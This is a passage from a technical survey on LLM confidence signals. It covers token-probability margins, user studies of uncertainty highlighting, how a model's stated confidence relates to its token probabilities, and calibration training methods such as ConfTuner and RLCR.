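| 7 | −0.041 | 0.96 | dark green | none | 9 (0.03) | 3.47 |
| . | −0.094 | 0.91 | dark green | none | , (0.06) | 2.72 |

Only "completed" stands out, and its runner-up means the same thing. The wrong digit, "7", is dark green. A reader who trusted the colors would check the verb and skip the date. Coloring by margin would mislead the reader in the same way, since the margin is 0.06 nats at "completed" and 3.47 at "7".

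Coloring only dates, names and quantities would remove the orange from "completed" but leave the date green. HiLDe also has the model judge how much an alternative would change the meaning, which should make synonyms less prominent. The only sign of the error is in the list of alternatives, where "9" appears with a probability of 3%, but the colors give the reader no reason to open that list.

*Visualize Token Probabilities and Model Confidence in LLM Predictions*, a tutorial for the ELI5 software library, includes a real example in which displayed probabilities make a guess look certain. GPT-4o had to extract a lamp's price from a description that doesn't give one. Its guess had a low probability, and two more samples gave 199.99 and 165.00. When the prompt asked for an analysis of the price first, GPT-4o settled on 225 dollars in the analysis and then repeated that guess with very high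 confidence. Bahuguna found that the probabilities of option letters also saturate after reasoning.

### Effects on accuracy

Several experiments have tested whether such displays help people catch mistakes. None showed a margin, or a token probability converted by a fitted calibration map, so they are indirect evidence about a margin-based display.

In an early study, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues had 30 programmers repair Python code from OpenAI's Codex, a model from before ChatGPT. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens whose probability was below 0.694, and one with highlights on tokens likely to need editing. To choose the tokens for the edit highlights, the researchers had six programmers repair each piece of code in an earlier session and marked the tokens that at least four of them had changed.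 With the 0.694 cut-off, both versions highlighted about the same amount of text.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit of 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers finished significantly faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The probability highlights gave no clear benefit over plain code on any measure.

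One task shows why. Participants had to write a number in base 7, and the only mistake the tests could detect was an extra "0" at the end of each result. The probability highlights marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return" and missed the "0", while the edit highlights marked only the "0". But the edit highlights were a best case, because they came from people who had already fixed the same code. A general version would have to predict edits to code that nobody has fixed yet. The study was also small, with participants from a single company, and 70% of the tasks in the other two conditions reached the time limit.

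In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) got a much better result from token probabilities. They asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length, using a search tool built on GPT-3. The tool colored only the measurements. One group saw those with a probability of 50% or less in red and the others in green, a second group saw only the red, and a third saw plain text. On the last task, where GPT-3 often gave a wrong measurement, 58% of the red-and-green group and 53% of the red-only group chose correctly, compared with 26% of the plain-text group. Most of the improvement came from people who saw red and searched again.

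The experiment's design made the color warnings more likely to work. Spatharioti and colleagues gave GPT-3 the true measurements for every query except the first one in the last task. Its mistakes therefore tended to have low probabilities, and searching again gave it access to the right figures. In ordinary use, models make some mistakes with high certainty, as Simhi and colleagues found. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a warning on a wrong number, but it doesn't show how often token probabilities would flag the wrong numbers.

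Bo and colleagues tested a less favorable case, in which the marks could fall anywhere in a long explanation. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About 100 of them saw the red and pink marks. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong by design.

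On the logic questions, among people whose first answer differed from the advice, the marks raised the share who ignored bad advice from 44% to 62%. The share who followed good advice fell from 66% to 52%, but this drop wasn't statistically significant. Overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. People mostly became more reluctant to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong. A fixed reminder to verify the answer did better, with 56% ignoring bad advice and 71% following good advice. There were only two logic questions, so the logic results may depend on where the marks fell. On the bean task, neither display clearly helped people tell good advice from bad.

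Villavicencio and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. They divided 192 people into four equal groups and gave everyone the same eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them correct. One group saw each word shaded by its token probabilities, with exact values on hover and a slider for the cut-off. Another saw one stated confidence for the whole answer. A third saw the answer as a diagram of a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a stated confidence. The last group saw no uncertainty information.

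| Display | Score shown | Agreed with the model | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Words | Token probability | 73.0% | 64.8% |
| Whole answer | Stated confidence | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Claim and arguments | Stated confidence | 66.9% | 64.6% |

Shading the words made people agree with the model more often, but no display significantly changed accuracy. Agreement with right answers rose from 83% to 89%, and agreement with wrong ones from 52% to 57%. Since half of the model's answers were wrong, these increases nearly canceled out. The displays differed in both the score and the level of detail, so the study can't separate their effects. The questions were also hard enough that some people who searched carefully still got them wrong.

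Readers may become more cautious or more likely to agree with an answer depending on how much of its text is marked. A mostly unshaded answer could look reassuring, while frequent red marks could make readers wary. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### What people prefer

In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) studied preferences in two experiments with 208 IBM employees. Their displays showed factuality scores, which measure how well each part of an answer agrees with a source, rather than token probabilities. In the first experiment, they set the scores by hand. In the second, they introduced errors into a correct answer and used software to measure how similar each edited part was to the original.

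Participants compared coloring everything, coloring only low scores, and printing the scores as numbers, each applied to single terms or whole phrases. In both experiments, they preferred a color on every phrase. Numbers on single terms did worst in the second experiment, where people rated how easy the answer felt to check at 3.6 out of 7 with these numbers and 4.8 with no markings. The study by Do and colleagues did not measure whether people found more errors.

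The programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues also disliked exact numbers. They didn't find one score for a whole program useful, because it didn't show them where to look. Some liked several shades, and many wanted an explanation of what might be wrong. They had little use for alternatives to a single token, because they could type those faster themselves, but thought alternatives for a whole line might help.

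People don't necessarily prefer the display that makes them more accurate, so a developer who chose a display by user ratings could easily discard one that works. In the car experiment, the red-and-green display more than doubled accuracy on the hard task, yet people rated the search experience 3.7 out of 5 with it and 4.2 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In pilot tests, Spatharioti and colleagues found more than two colors less effective, although the IBM employees liked a full range of colors. Bo and colleagues found that their marks lowered ratings of the advice's accuracy and helpfulness.

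### Trust in the display itself

A display can also make people trust a system more without improving its answers. In the first experiment by Do and colleagues, every version of the answer had the same wording, and about half of it was false. Average trust in the system was 2.6 out of 7 for the plain text and between 3.2 and 3.6 for the six marked versions. In the second experiment, five of the six marked versions raised trust significantly.

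Some of this extra trust was probably reasonable. The scores were built to match the errors, so people could see the system flag its own mistakes. Trust rose among those who had already judged the answer inaccurate and fell among the few who had thought it accurate. But everyone saw the plain version first, so the order may have influenced the ratings. Token probabilities would also justify less trust, because they would leave an error like "1887" in dark green.

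Some uncertainty displays may lead people to check answers less. Villavicencio and colleagues let people open the model's links or search the web before answering. When people saw the diagram of arguments, they opened links on 32% of questions and searched on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% when they saw no uncertainty. Their reported confidence in the model was no higher. Word shading increased agreement but did not significantly change how often people checked. The groups did not differ significantly in the trust they reported at the end, so asking users whether they trust a system can miss changes in how they use it.

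Several of the programmers took the absence of a highlight to mean that the code was correct. The base 7 program also failed to handle one special case, and highlighting cannot mark missing code. A display that marks only low scores should include a note that unmarked text can still be wrong.

### What a label can truthfully say

A margin by itself supports a statement about the model's alternatives: it had a close second choice, or it didn't. A statement about how often such answers are right needs a record of marked answers. The labels on the left below stay within what the software knows:

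| What the software has | Truthful label | Label that claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow margin between option letters | "Close second choice: A, Venus" | "This answer is probably wrong" |
| A narrow margin between words | "The model nearly wrote 'finished' here" | "The AI is unsure of this fact" |
| A wide margin, or a high lower bound | "No close second choice" | "Verified" or "Certain" |
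| A margin and a calibration map tested on similar questions | "About 75% of test answers with a similar score were right" | "This answer is 75% true" |

Showing the model's second choice tells a reader more than the word "uncertain", because the reader can see at once that "finished" is a harmless alternative and that "Venus" is a different planet. Showing the second choice also requires no labeled data. But a label that gives the ratio between the two choices can mislead readers, because many would take "three times as probable" to mean a 75% chance of being right. If the developer has measured how often such answers are correct, the label should give that figure first.

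Names for confidence bands need the same care. LLM-FACETS calls any token probability of 0.8 or more "very high" confidence, so the "7" in "1887" would get that label. A safer method is to sort graded answers into bands by margin, measure the accuracy of each band, and print that figure next to the band's name. If 85% of the answers in the "high" band were right, the reader can see that and decide whether it is good enough.

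The figure's precision also depends on how many test answers it is based on. If 15 of 20 answers in a band were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. With 150 right out of 200, the range narrows to about 69% to 81%. The larger sample supports the label "roughly three in four", but the smaller one supports little beyond "more than half".

Readers need to know where the number comes from. Bo and colleagues told people that their colors meant "uncertain" and "slightly uncertain", but not that the colors came from log-probabilities. Some participants in the medical study complained that they couldn't tell how the system had determined its certainty. A short note next to the label could explain this, such as "Based on 200 marked answers to questions of this type from the current model." If the model or prompt changes, the software should remove the percentage until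 the developer has measured it again.

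## Whether a model's stated confidence follows its margin

A model's stated confidence, such as "80% sure", takes almost no extra computing to obtain and requires no log-probabilities. For models that don't return log-probabilities, it is often the only confidence score available from a single response. Stated confidence could replace the margin if the two rose and fell together, but recent studies found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between stated confidence and token probability. These studies did not use margins in nats, but for option letters the margin is closely related to token probability.

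### What a model could read

The text that a model continues from doesn't record the margin, but later tokens can use some of the network's earlier computation. The network computes a hidden state for each token in every layer, and attention lets later tokens draw on the hidden states of earlier ones. Attention in each layer takes its input from the layer below, so the output of the last layer, which produces the logits, is not available to later tokens. The outputs of the earlier layers are available, and they may already contain much of the information that determines the margin. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, considers it plausible that models use a signal of this kind.

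*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, computes its confidence right after its answer or later, at the end of the prompt, when it has to give a rating. The prompt showed a trivia question and the model's own answer, then asked for one of ten confidence levels.

They first used steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs. The direction they added was the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. Adding it at the line break after the answer changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the next token had no effect. Steering at the last token of the prompt worked best in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the information moves there from the line break.

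Next, they copied the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one. This lowered the stated confidence more than copying between two high-confidence cases did, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Using a shorter prompt, they also blocked the last token's attention to different parts of the text. Blocking attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking attention to the line break changed about 21%.

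The network therefore seems to evaluate an answer as soon as it is complete and store the result. The blocking did not change most ratings, so there are probably other routes as well. A similar pattern appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in a reasoning model.

The stored result is not simply the margin. Steering at the token just before the answer, where the hidden state produces the logits for the answer's first token, did not change the stated confidence. Six measures based on log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Yet average log-probability and stated confidence predicted correct answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.71 respectively.

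### How closely the two agree

An earlier study, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, measured the agreement directly in six models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers took the probability of the chosen letter as a share of the total for all the letters. They then asked the model to rate the answer on six levels from "very certain" to "very uncertain". The request attributed the answer to "a language model", to reduce any bias toward the model's own work. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations across the five datasets, where 1 means that both scores put the answers in the same order:

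| Model | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned with human feedback | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Zephyr-7B | −0.14 | 0.15 |
| Phi-2 | −0.05 | 0.07 |

Agreement was higher in the GPT models with more post-training, although GPT-4 differs from the others in many ways besides post-training. The paper marks every correlation as statistically significant, including one of 0.00, so the small values deserve little weight. Coarse ratings also limit the correlation, because when a model nearly always answers "very certain", its ratings can't reflect small differences in probability.

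Some of the disagreements are reasonable. When asked where "you" met your best friend since kindergarten, a model gave the answer "school" a probability of 0.99 but a stated confidence of only 0.2. A wide margin made sense because school was clearly the best option, but so did low confidence, because the question has no single right answer.

More recent models show similar agreement. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, Google DeepMind, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between the two scores in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, so each score accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variance in the other.

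### Which one better predicts right answers

Studies seem to disagree on whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities better predict correctness. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4, often stated confidence that was better calibrated than their internal probabilities, according to *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026). In a large medical study, token probabilities were the better predictor.

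In that study, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. Each model wrote an option letter followed by a confidence from 0 to 100. The table compares the AUROC of that number with the AUROC of the letter's probability:

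| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Token probability won for every model, largely because the stated numbers hardly varied. The models wrote high numbers, usually multiples of 5, for right and wrong answers alike. GPT-3.5's confidence was above the best cut-off, 98, for 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. A score that only sorts answers into "above" and "below" has an AUROC of

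$$\frac{1 + 0.95 - 0.91}{2} = 0.52$$

which is the figure in the table. The rest of GPT-3.5's scale therefore added almost nothing.

When GPT-4o's answers were split at the best cut-off on token probability, 98% of those above it were right, compared with 66% of those below. Splitting them by stated confidence instead gave 95% and 79%. The token-probability cut-off rounds to 100%, so a margin in nats would be easier to work with. The advantage of token probabilities may depend on the questions. On a medical exam from mainland China, the AUROC of token probabilities fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

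Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues got a different result when they had seven models grade students' science answers. For each item in a marking scheme, the model wrote "yes" or "no" and a confidence from 1 to 10. This table averages the results over three models of up to 20 billion parameters and four of at least 70 billion. The error rates come from the token-probability runs:

| Models and dataset | Error rate | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
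|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, RiceChem | 0.276 | 0.212 | 0.162 | 0.565 | 0.593 |
| Small, SciEntsBank | 0.246 | 0.215 | 0.208 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Small, Beetle | 0.288 | 0.251 | 0.221 | 0.557 | 0.570 |
| Large, RiceChem | 0.256 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.644 | 0.612 |
| Large, SciEntsBank | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.121 | 0.657 | 0.639 |
| Large, Beetle | 0.268 | 0.262 | 0.156 | 0.618 | 0.635 |

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability in every row, which is the paper's main result. But neither score separated correct from incorrect answers well, and in the large models token probability had the higher AUROC on two of the three datasets. Agreement among five samples, which takes five times as much compute, had a lower AUROC than both in four of the six rows.

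The ECE result reflects the scale of the confidence scores more than the models' insight into individual grades. In the large models, the token ECE is almost equal to the error rate, which suggests that token confidence is saturated near 1. Four of the seven models reason before they write a verdict, which would help explain the saturation. The researchers converted the stated ratings by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9, which turns a 9 into 0.89. That brings the scores closer to an accuracy of about 75%, even if the ratings contain no information about which grades are right.

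The studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Tian and colleagues and the grading study found that stated confidence was better calibrated before any correction, while Bentegeac and colleagues found that token probabilities ranked answers better. A developer with marked answers can fit a calibration map to correct the scale of either score, so ranking should matter more to them. Token probabilities rank answers much better when a model writes an option letter immediately, but their advantage is small or inconsistent in the grading tasks. Kim and Kang also found that changing the prompt can reverse which score ranks answers better.

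### Confidence and the choice to abstain

A usable confidence signal should affect what a model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this with 1,000 four-option factual questions. The models answered every question and rated their confidence in a separate request. The researchers took the token probability of each answer and adjusted it by temperature scaling. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

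GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its token confidence from the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on. This effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty or of how well Wikipedia text matched the question. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models, even though it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

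To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B's hidden states toward low or high confidence. The model abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% when steered toward low confidence, and 7.0% when steered toward high confidence. The researchers estimate that 67% of the effect came from shifting probability between abstaining and the other options, and 26% from a change in how the model turned its confidence into a choice.

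The experiment shows that the direction controls abstention, but it doesn't clearly show that the direction represents confidence in the answer. The researchers built the direction by contrasting cases where the model strongly preferred its best option to abstaining with cases where that preference was weak. A direction built this way would probably change abstention whatever else it represented. Accuracy also varied little, from 59.2% when the steered model answered a third of the questions to 53.7% when it answered 93% of them.

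In another experiment, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o was too cautious. When its token confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%, it still abstained half the time. Kalai and colleagues found that newer models instead answered too often.

### Predicting the decision and predicting the truth

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked what stated confidence actually tracks. A model first answers a question and then, in a separate request, rates its confidence. Later it sees its answer again and chooses between committing, which would show the answer to a user, and abstaining. For each confidence score, Kumaran computed two AUROCs on the same questions and subtracted one from the other:

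$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive gap means that the score separates the answers the model commits to from those it withholds better than it separates right answers from wrong ones. The table covers four models that answered without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) on two sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Score | AUROC for correctness | Range of gaps | Median gap |
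|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten levels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The median for the 0-to-100 scale excludes Gemma 4 on one dataset, where it wrote "100" more than 98% of the time. Stated confidence usually predicted the model's decision better than it predicted the truth, while token probability predicted both about equally well. The pattern was similar when Kumaran removed the prompt's warning that some questions had no correct answer. It also appeared in four reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted the truth in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

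Stated confidence may still be an estimate of correctness when the gap is positive. Suppose a model makes poor estimates of its chance of being right and withholds every answer with an estimate below 60%. The estimates then predict whether it withholds an answer with an AUROC of 1, even if their AUROC for correctness is only 0.6.

Kumaran therefore fitted a straight line to predict stated confidence from token probability, and tested the part of stated confidence that the line did not explain. For the ten-level ratings, this remainder predicted the decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. In the reverse calculation, the part of token probability that stated confidence did not explain had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for the decision.

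Kumaran concludes from this that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit. The data also fit a simpler account, in which the model tries to estimate whether its answer is correct and acts on that estimate, including its errors. In this account, the estimate is $s = t + e$, where $t$ is the evidence in the token probability and $e$ is an error unrelated to correctness. If the model abstains whenever $s$ is too low, the error affects both its stated confidence and its decision to answer. Removing $t$ leaves $e$, which predicts the decision but not correctness. Similarly, a person who overrates their knowledge of geography will sound sure of their answers and bet on them. Kumaran accepts that a poorly calibrated estimate can still count as confidence.

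The prompts may also have contributed to the gap. The requests for a rating and for a decision both include the model's earlier answer, while the token probability comes from when the model gave that answer. Similar prompts could produce similar errors. Under any of these explanations, high stated confidence is better evidence that the model will stand by an answer than that the answer is right.

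### Activation experiments in Gemma

Kumaran also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to test whether Gemma 4 31B's hidden states predicted its later decision to commit or abstain. At the token right after the answer, before the model had seen any request to make that decision, the probes predicted it with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal about the decision appeared later.

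Some difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is expected, because correctness depends partly on facts the network may never have learned. The decision depends only on the network and its prompt, so hidden states could in principle predict it almost perfectly. The two probes also used nearly orthogonal directions (cosine −0.01), which is more informative than the difference in scores. If Gemma committed to answers mainly because of an internal signal that they were right, the directions would probably overlap.

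The hidden states also formed two groups along the decision direction. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the cases, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma later abstained. The hidden states therefore contained something close to a yes-or-no decision before Gemma had to choose whether to abstain.

For the steering experiment, Kumaran built one direction from cases with high and low stated confidence and another from cases with high and low token confidence. Their cosine was between 0.35 and 0.48 in the relevant layers, so 12% to 23% of each direction (the squared cosine) lay along the other. Kumaran removed this shared part from the stated-confidence direction and added the rest to the hidden state where Gemma makes its decision. Steering toward low confidence raised abstention, and steering toward high confidence slightly lowered its already low rate. Adding the part specific to token confidence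 also changed abstention.

In Gemma 3 27B, the two directions had a cosine of about 0.80 in the most important layer, an overlap of 64%. Kumaran considered this overlap too large to separate them reliably and did not repeat the steering in this model. Stated and token confidence may therefore be more closely linked in some models than in others.

### Delegating instead of reporting

Ackerman tested whether models can act on their confidence, without asking them to report it. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions. It then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it finds hard.

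The 17 models and settings dated from 2024 and 2025, with GPT-5 among the newest. Ackerman compared each model's decisions about whether to delegate with the entropy of its option probabilities on the same questions outside the game. The analysis controlled for visible clues to difficulty, such as topic and question length. Most of the models that returned token probabilities delegated more when their entropy had been high, with partial correlations of up to nearly 0.5. The correlation between delegating and whether the earlier answer had been right never exceeded about 0.3.

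Visible clues, such as the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer, often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Nearly 30% of the clues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

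In a second game, more directly connected to the margin, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. When they changed their answer, most models usually picked the original runner-up. This suggests that they have some access to the ranking of the options, though not necessarily to the distance between them. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, none of the alternative strategies Ackerman considered could explain the changes on either question set.

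### Stated confidence after long reasoning

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) found that DeepSeek R1-32B was often overconfident when it gave an answer and then a confidence rating without much reasoning. Making it write a long chain of reasoning first greatly improved the ratings, even on simple factual questions that normally need no reasoning. A separate model that read only the reasoning reconstructed very similar ratings. The useful information was therefore in the text, where the model had brought up alternative answers.

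Reasoning can thus improve stated confidence while saturating the margin. Kumaran's results on reasoning models fit this. Stated confidence had a higher AUROC for correctness than token scores in four of the seven combinations of model and dataset where token scores were available, even though Kumaran read some of those scores shortly before the reasoning ended to reduce saturation. The large advantage of token probabilities on medical questions may not hold for models that reason first.

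### Reading a signal or judging the text

The swap experiment in Gemma 3 is the strongest evidence that models use an internal signal. Changing one hidden state changed the stated confidence while the question and answer stayed the same, which would be hard to explain if the rating depended only on their text. Ackerman's correlations also support this view because they remain after controlling for visible clues, although no set of controls can cover every such clue.

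However, the signal may itself be a judgment of the text. The network builds it from the answer's tokens, and Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues interpret it as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Another model could make a similar evaluation from the same words, as the separate reader did with DeepSeek's reasoning. When Kumar and colleagues presented answers to GPT-4 as another model's work, its ratings still correlated moderately with its own token probabilities.

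Most of these experiments asked for confidence in a separate request. The hidden states from the original answer are gone by then, and the network computes new ones from the text in the prompt. The model therefore has no record of having nearly chosen A over B. But unlike an outside reader, it still has the weights that produced the answer, and these may lead it to the same near tie when it processes the question again.

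In a direct test, one model would write answers, and both it and a second, equally capable model would rate them. If the first model's ratings predicted its mistakes better than the second model's ratings did, they would have to contain information that was not in the text. Ackerman notes that some researchers define introspection this way, as access to information that a third party lacks.

Both views are probably partly right, but neither implies that a model's stated confidence directly measures its margin. A developer who wants to show users the margin has to compute it from log-probabilities, unless the model has been trained to report a number that follows it.

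## Building and training a self-report on the margin

An untrained model's stated confidence follows its margin only loosely, so a developer who wants a self-report based on the margin has to build the connection. There are four main designs. In all of them, a developer can measure calibration on answers already marked right or wrong, but they differ in what anyone can check about a single answer:

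| Design | What can be checked for one answer |
|---|---|
| Software attaches a calibrated number to the answer | Whether the number follows from the log-probabilities and the map |
| The model receives the number and puts it into words | Whether the words match the number |
| Developers train the model to state a number | Nothing, unless someone also records another score |
| Software compares the model's statement with its margin and flags disagreements | Whether the two agree |

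The simplest design attaches the confidence number to the model's answer as a label. The number never passes through the model, so the model can't distort it. The model's text may still contradict the label, for example when an answer labeled "44%" begins "This is certainly B".

Giving the number to the model can remove that clash. The margin exists only once the model has written its answer, so the software needs a second request that supplies the answer and the 44% and asks for a reply to the user. A program can easily find "44%" in the reply, but it can check a phrase like "fairly likely" only against an agreed scale. There seem to be few published tests of this design. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites one from 2022, in which Mielke and colleagues trained a model to write responses that depended on a confidence estimate from a separate probe, not on a margin.

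Tests of the comparison design also seem rare. The closest is a filter in SECL, a training method introduced in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026). SECL sorts a model's stated confidence and a score based on P(True) into ten bins, and trains on a question only if the two are more than one bin apart. With Llama 3.2-3B, this filter alone selected 56% of the questions, even though the training was meant to reduce the disagreement. Allowing a two-bin difference still selected 33%. If a system flagged that many answers, people would probably stop reading the flags. Agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is correct, because a model with a firm misconception can have a wide margin and state high confidence.

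The remaining design, training the model to state a number, has had far more testing. It also works when an interface returns no log-probabilities, as long as the developer can train the model.

### Why an honest number scores best

Most of these training methods use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the questions of some type and states a confidence of $q$ on all of them. Its average penalty is

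$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = 0.21 + (q-0.7)^2$$

The penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% or 90%, and 0.30 if it states 100%. Only better answers can lower the penalty below 0.21, and stating anything other than 70% raises it. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Squaring the difference between confidence and outcome is essential. If the penalty were the absolute difference, a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training would push it to claim certainty.

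### ConfTuner

A model states its confidence in tokens, and a training loss needs something it can adjust smoothly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, solve this by applying the Brier score to the probabilities of the confidence tokens. The model answers a question and begins to write its confidence. At that position, software takes the logits of the permitted numbers, from 0 to 100, and applies softmax to them alone. The loss is

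$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of writing the number $i$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "50" a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.586. Training then shifts probability toward lower numbers.

Li, Wu and colleagues prove that the average loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. A fully trained model would therefore write "70" with near certainty when its chance of being right is 70%. The margin between confidence tokens would be very wide, but it would show only that the model strongly favored one number.

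They trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and tested them on that dataset and four others. The averages here cover all five:

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 0.480 | 0.277 | 0.592 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 0.041 | 0.108 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 0.631 | 0.378 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.686 |
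| Ministral-8B, before | 0.677 | 0.439 | 0.522 |
| Ministral-8B, after | 0.103 | 0.188 | 0.681 |

The gains were uneven. Qwen's ECE on GSM8K barely changed, from 0.131 to 0.130, and Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA, a set of questions with unstated reasoning steps, stayed near chance. But the method needed only 2,000 marked answers and four minutes of training on four GPUs. The ability also carried over to confidence expressed in words. When the Llama model rated its confidence as high, medium or low, its average AUROC rose from 0.572 before training to 0.651 after.

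In another experiment, Li, Wu and colleagues trained Llama to rate answers written by GPT-4o. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's hidden states or margins, so a model can learn to give useful confidence ratings without either.

### RLCR

RLCR, the method Damani and colleagues propose, trains the answer and the confidence together. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$. The reward is

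$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

with $y$ again 1 or 0. Training uses a version of GRPO, an algorithm that generates several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence gets −0.81, and one stated with 10% confidence gets −0.01.

With this reward, a model can't gain by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, even though its confidence would then be perfectly accurate. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $p$ as its confidence, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. An answer that is 70% likely to be right gets 0.49 on average, while a deliberate mistake gets zero.

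This would no longer hold if the logarithmic penalty used in Platt scaling replaced the Brier term. At $p = 0.5$, an honest model's average reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the deliberate mistake would earn a higher reward. The same is true for any answer less than about 65% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules also work if their penalties are bounded.

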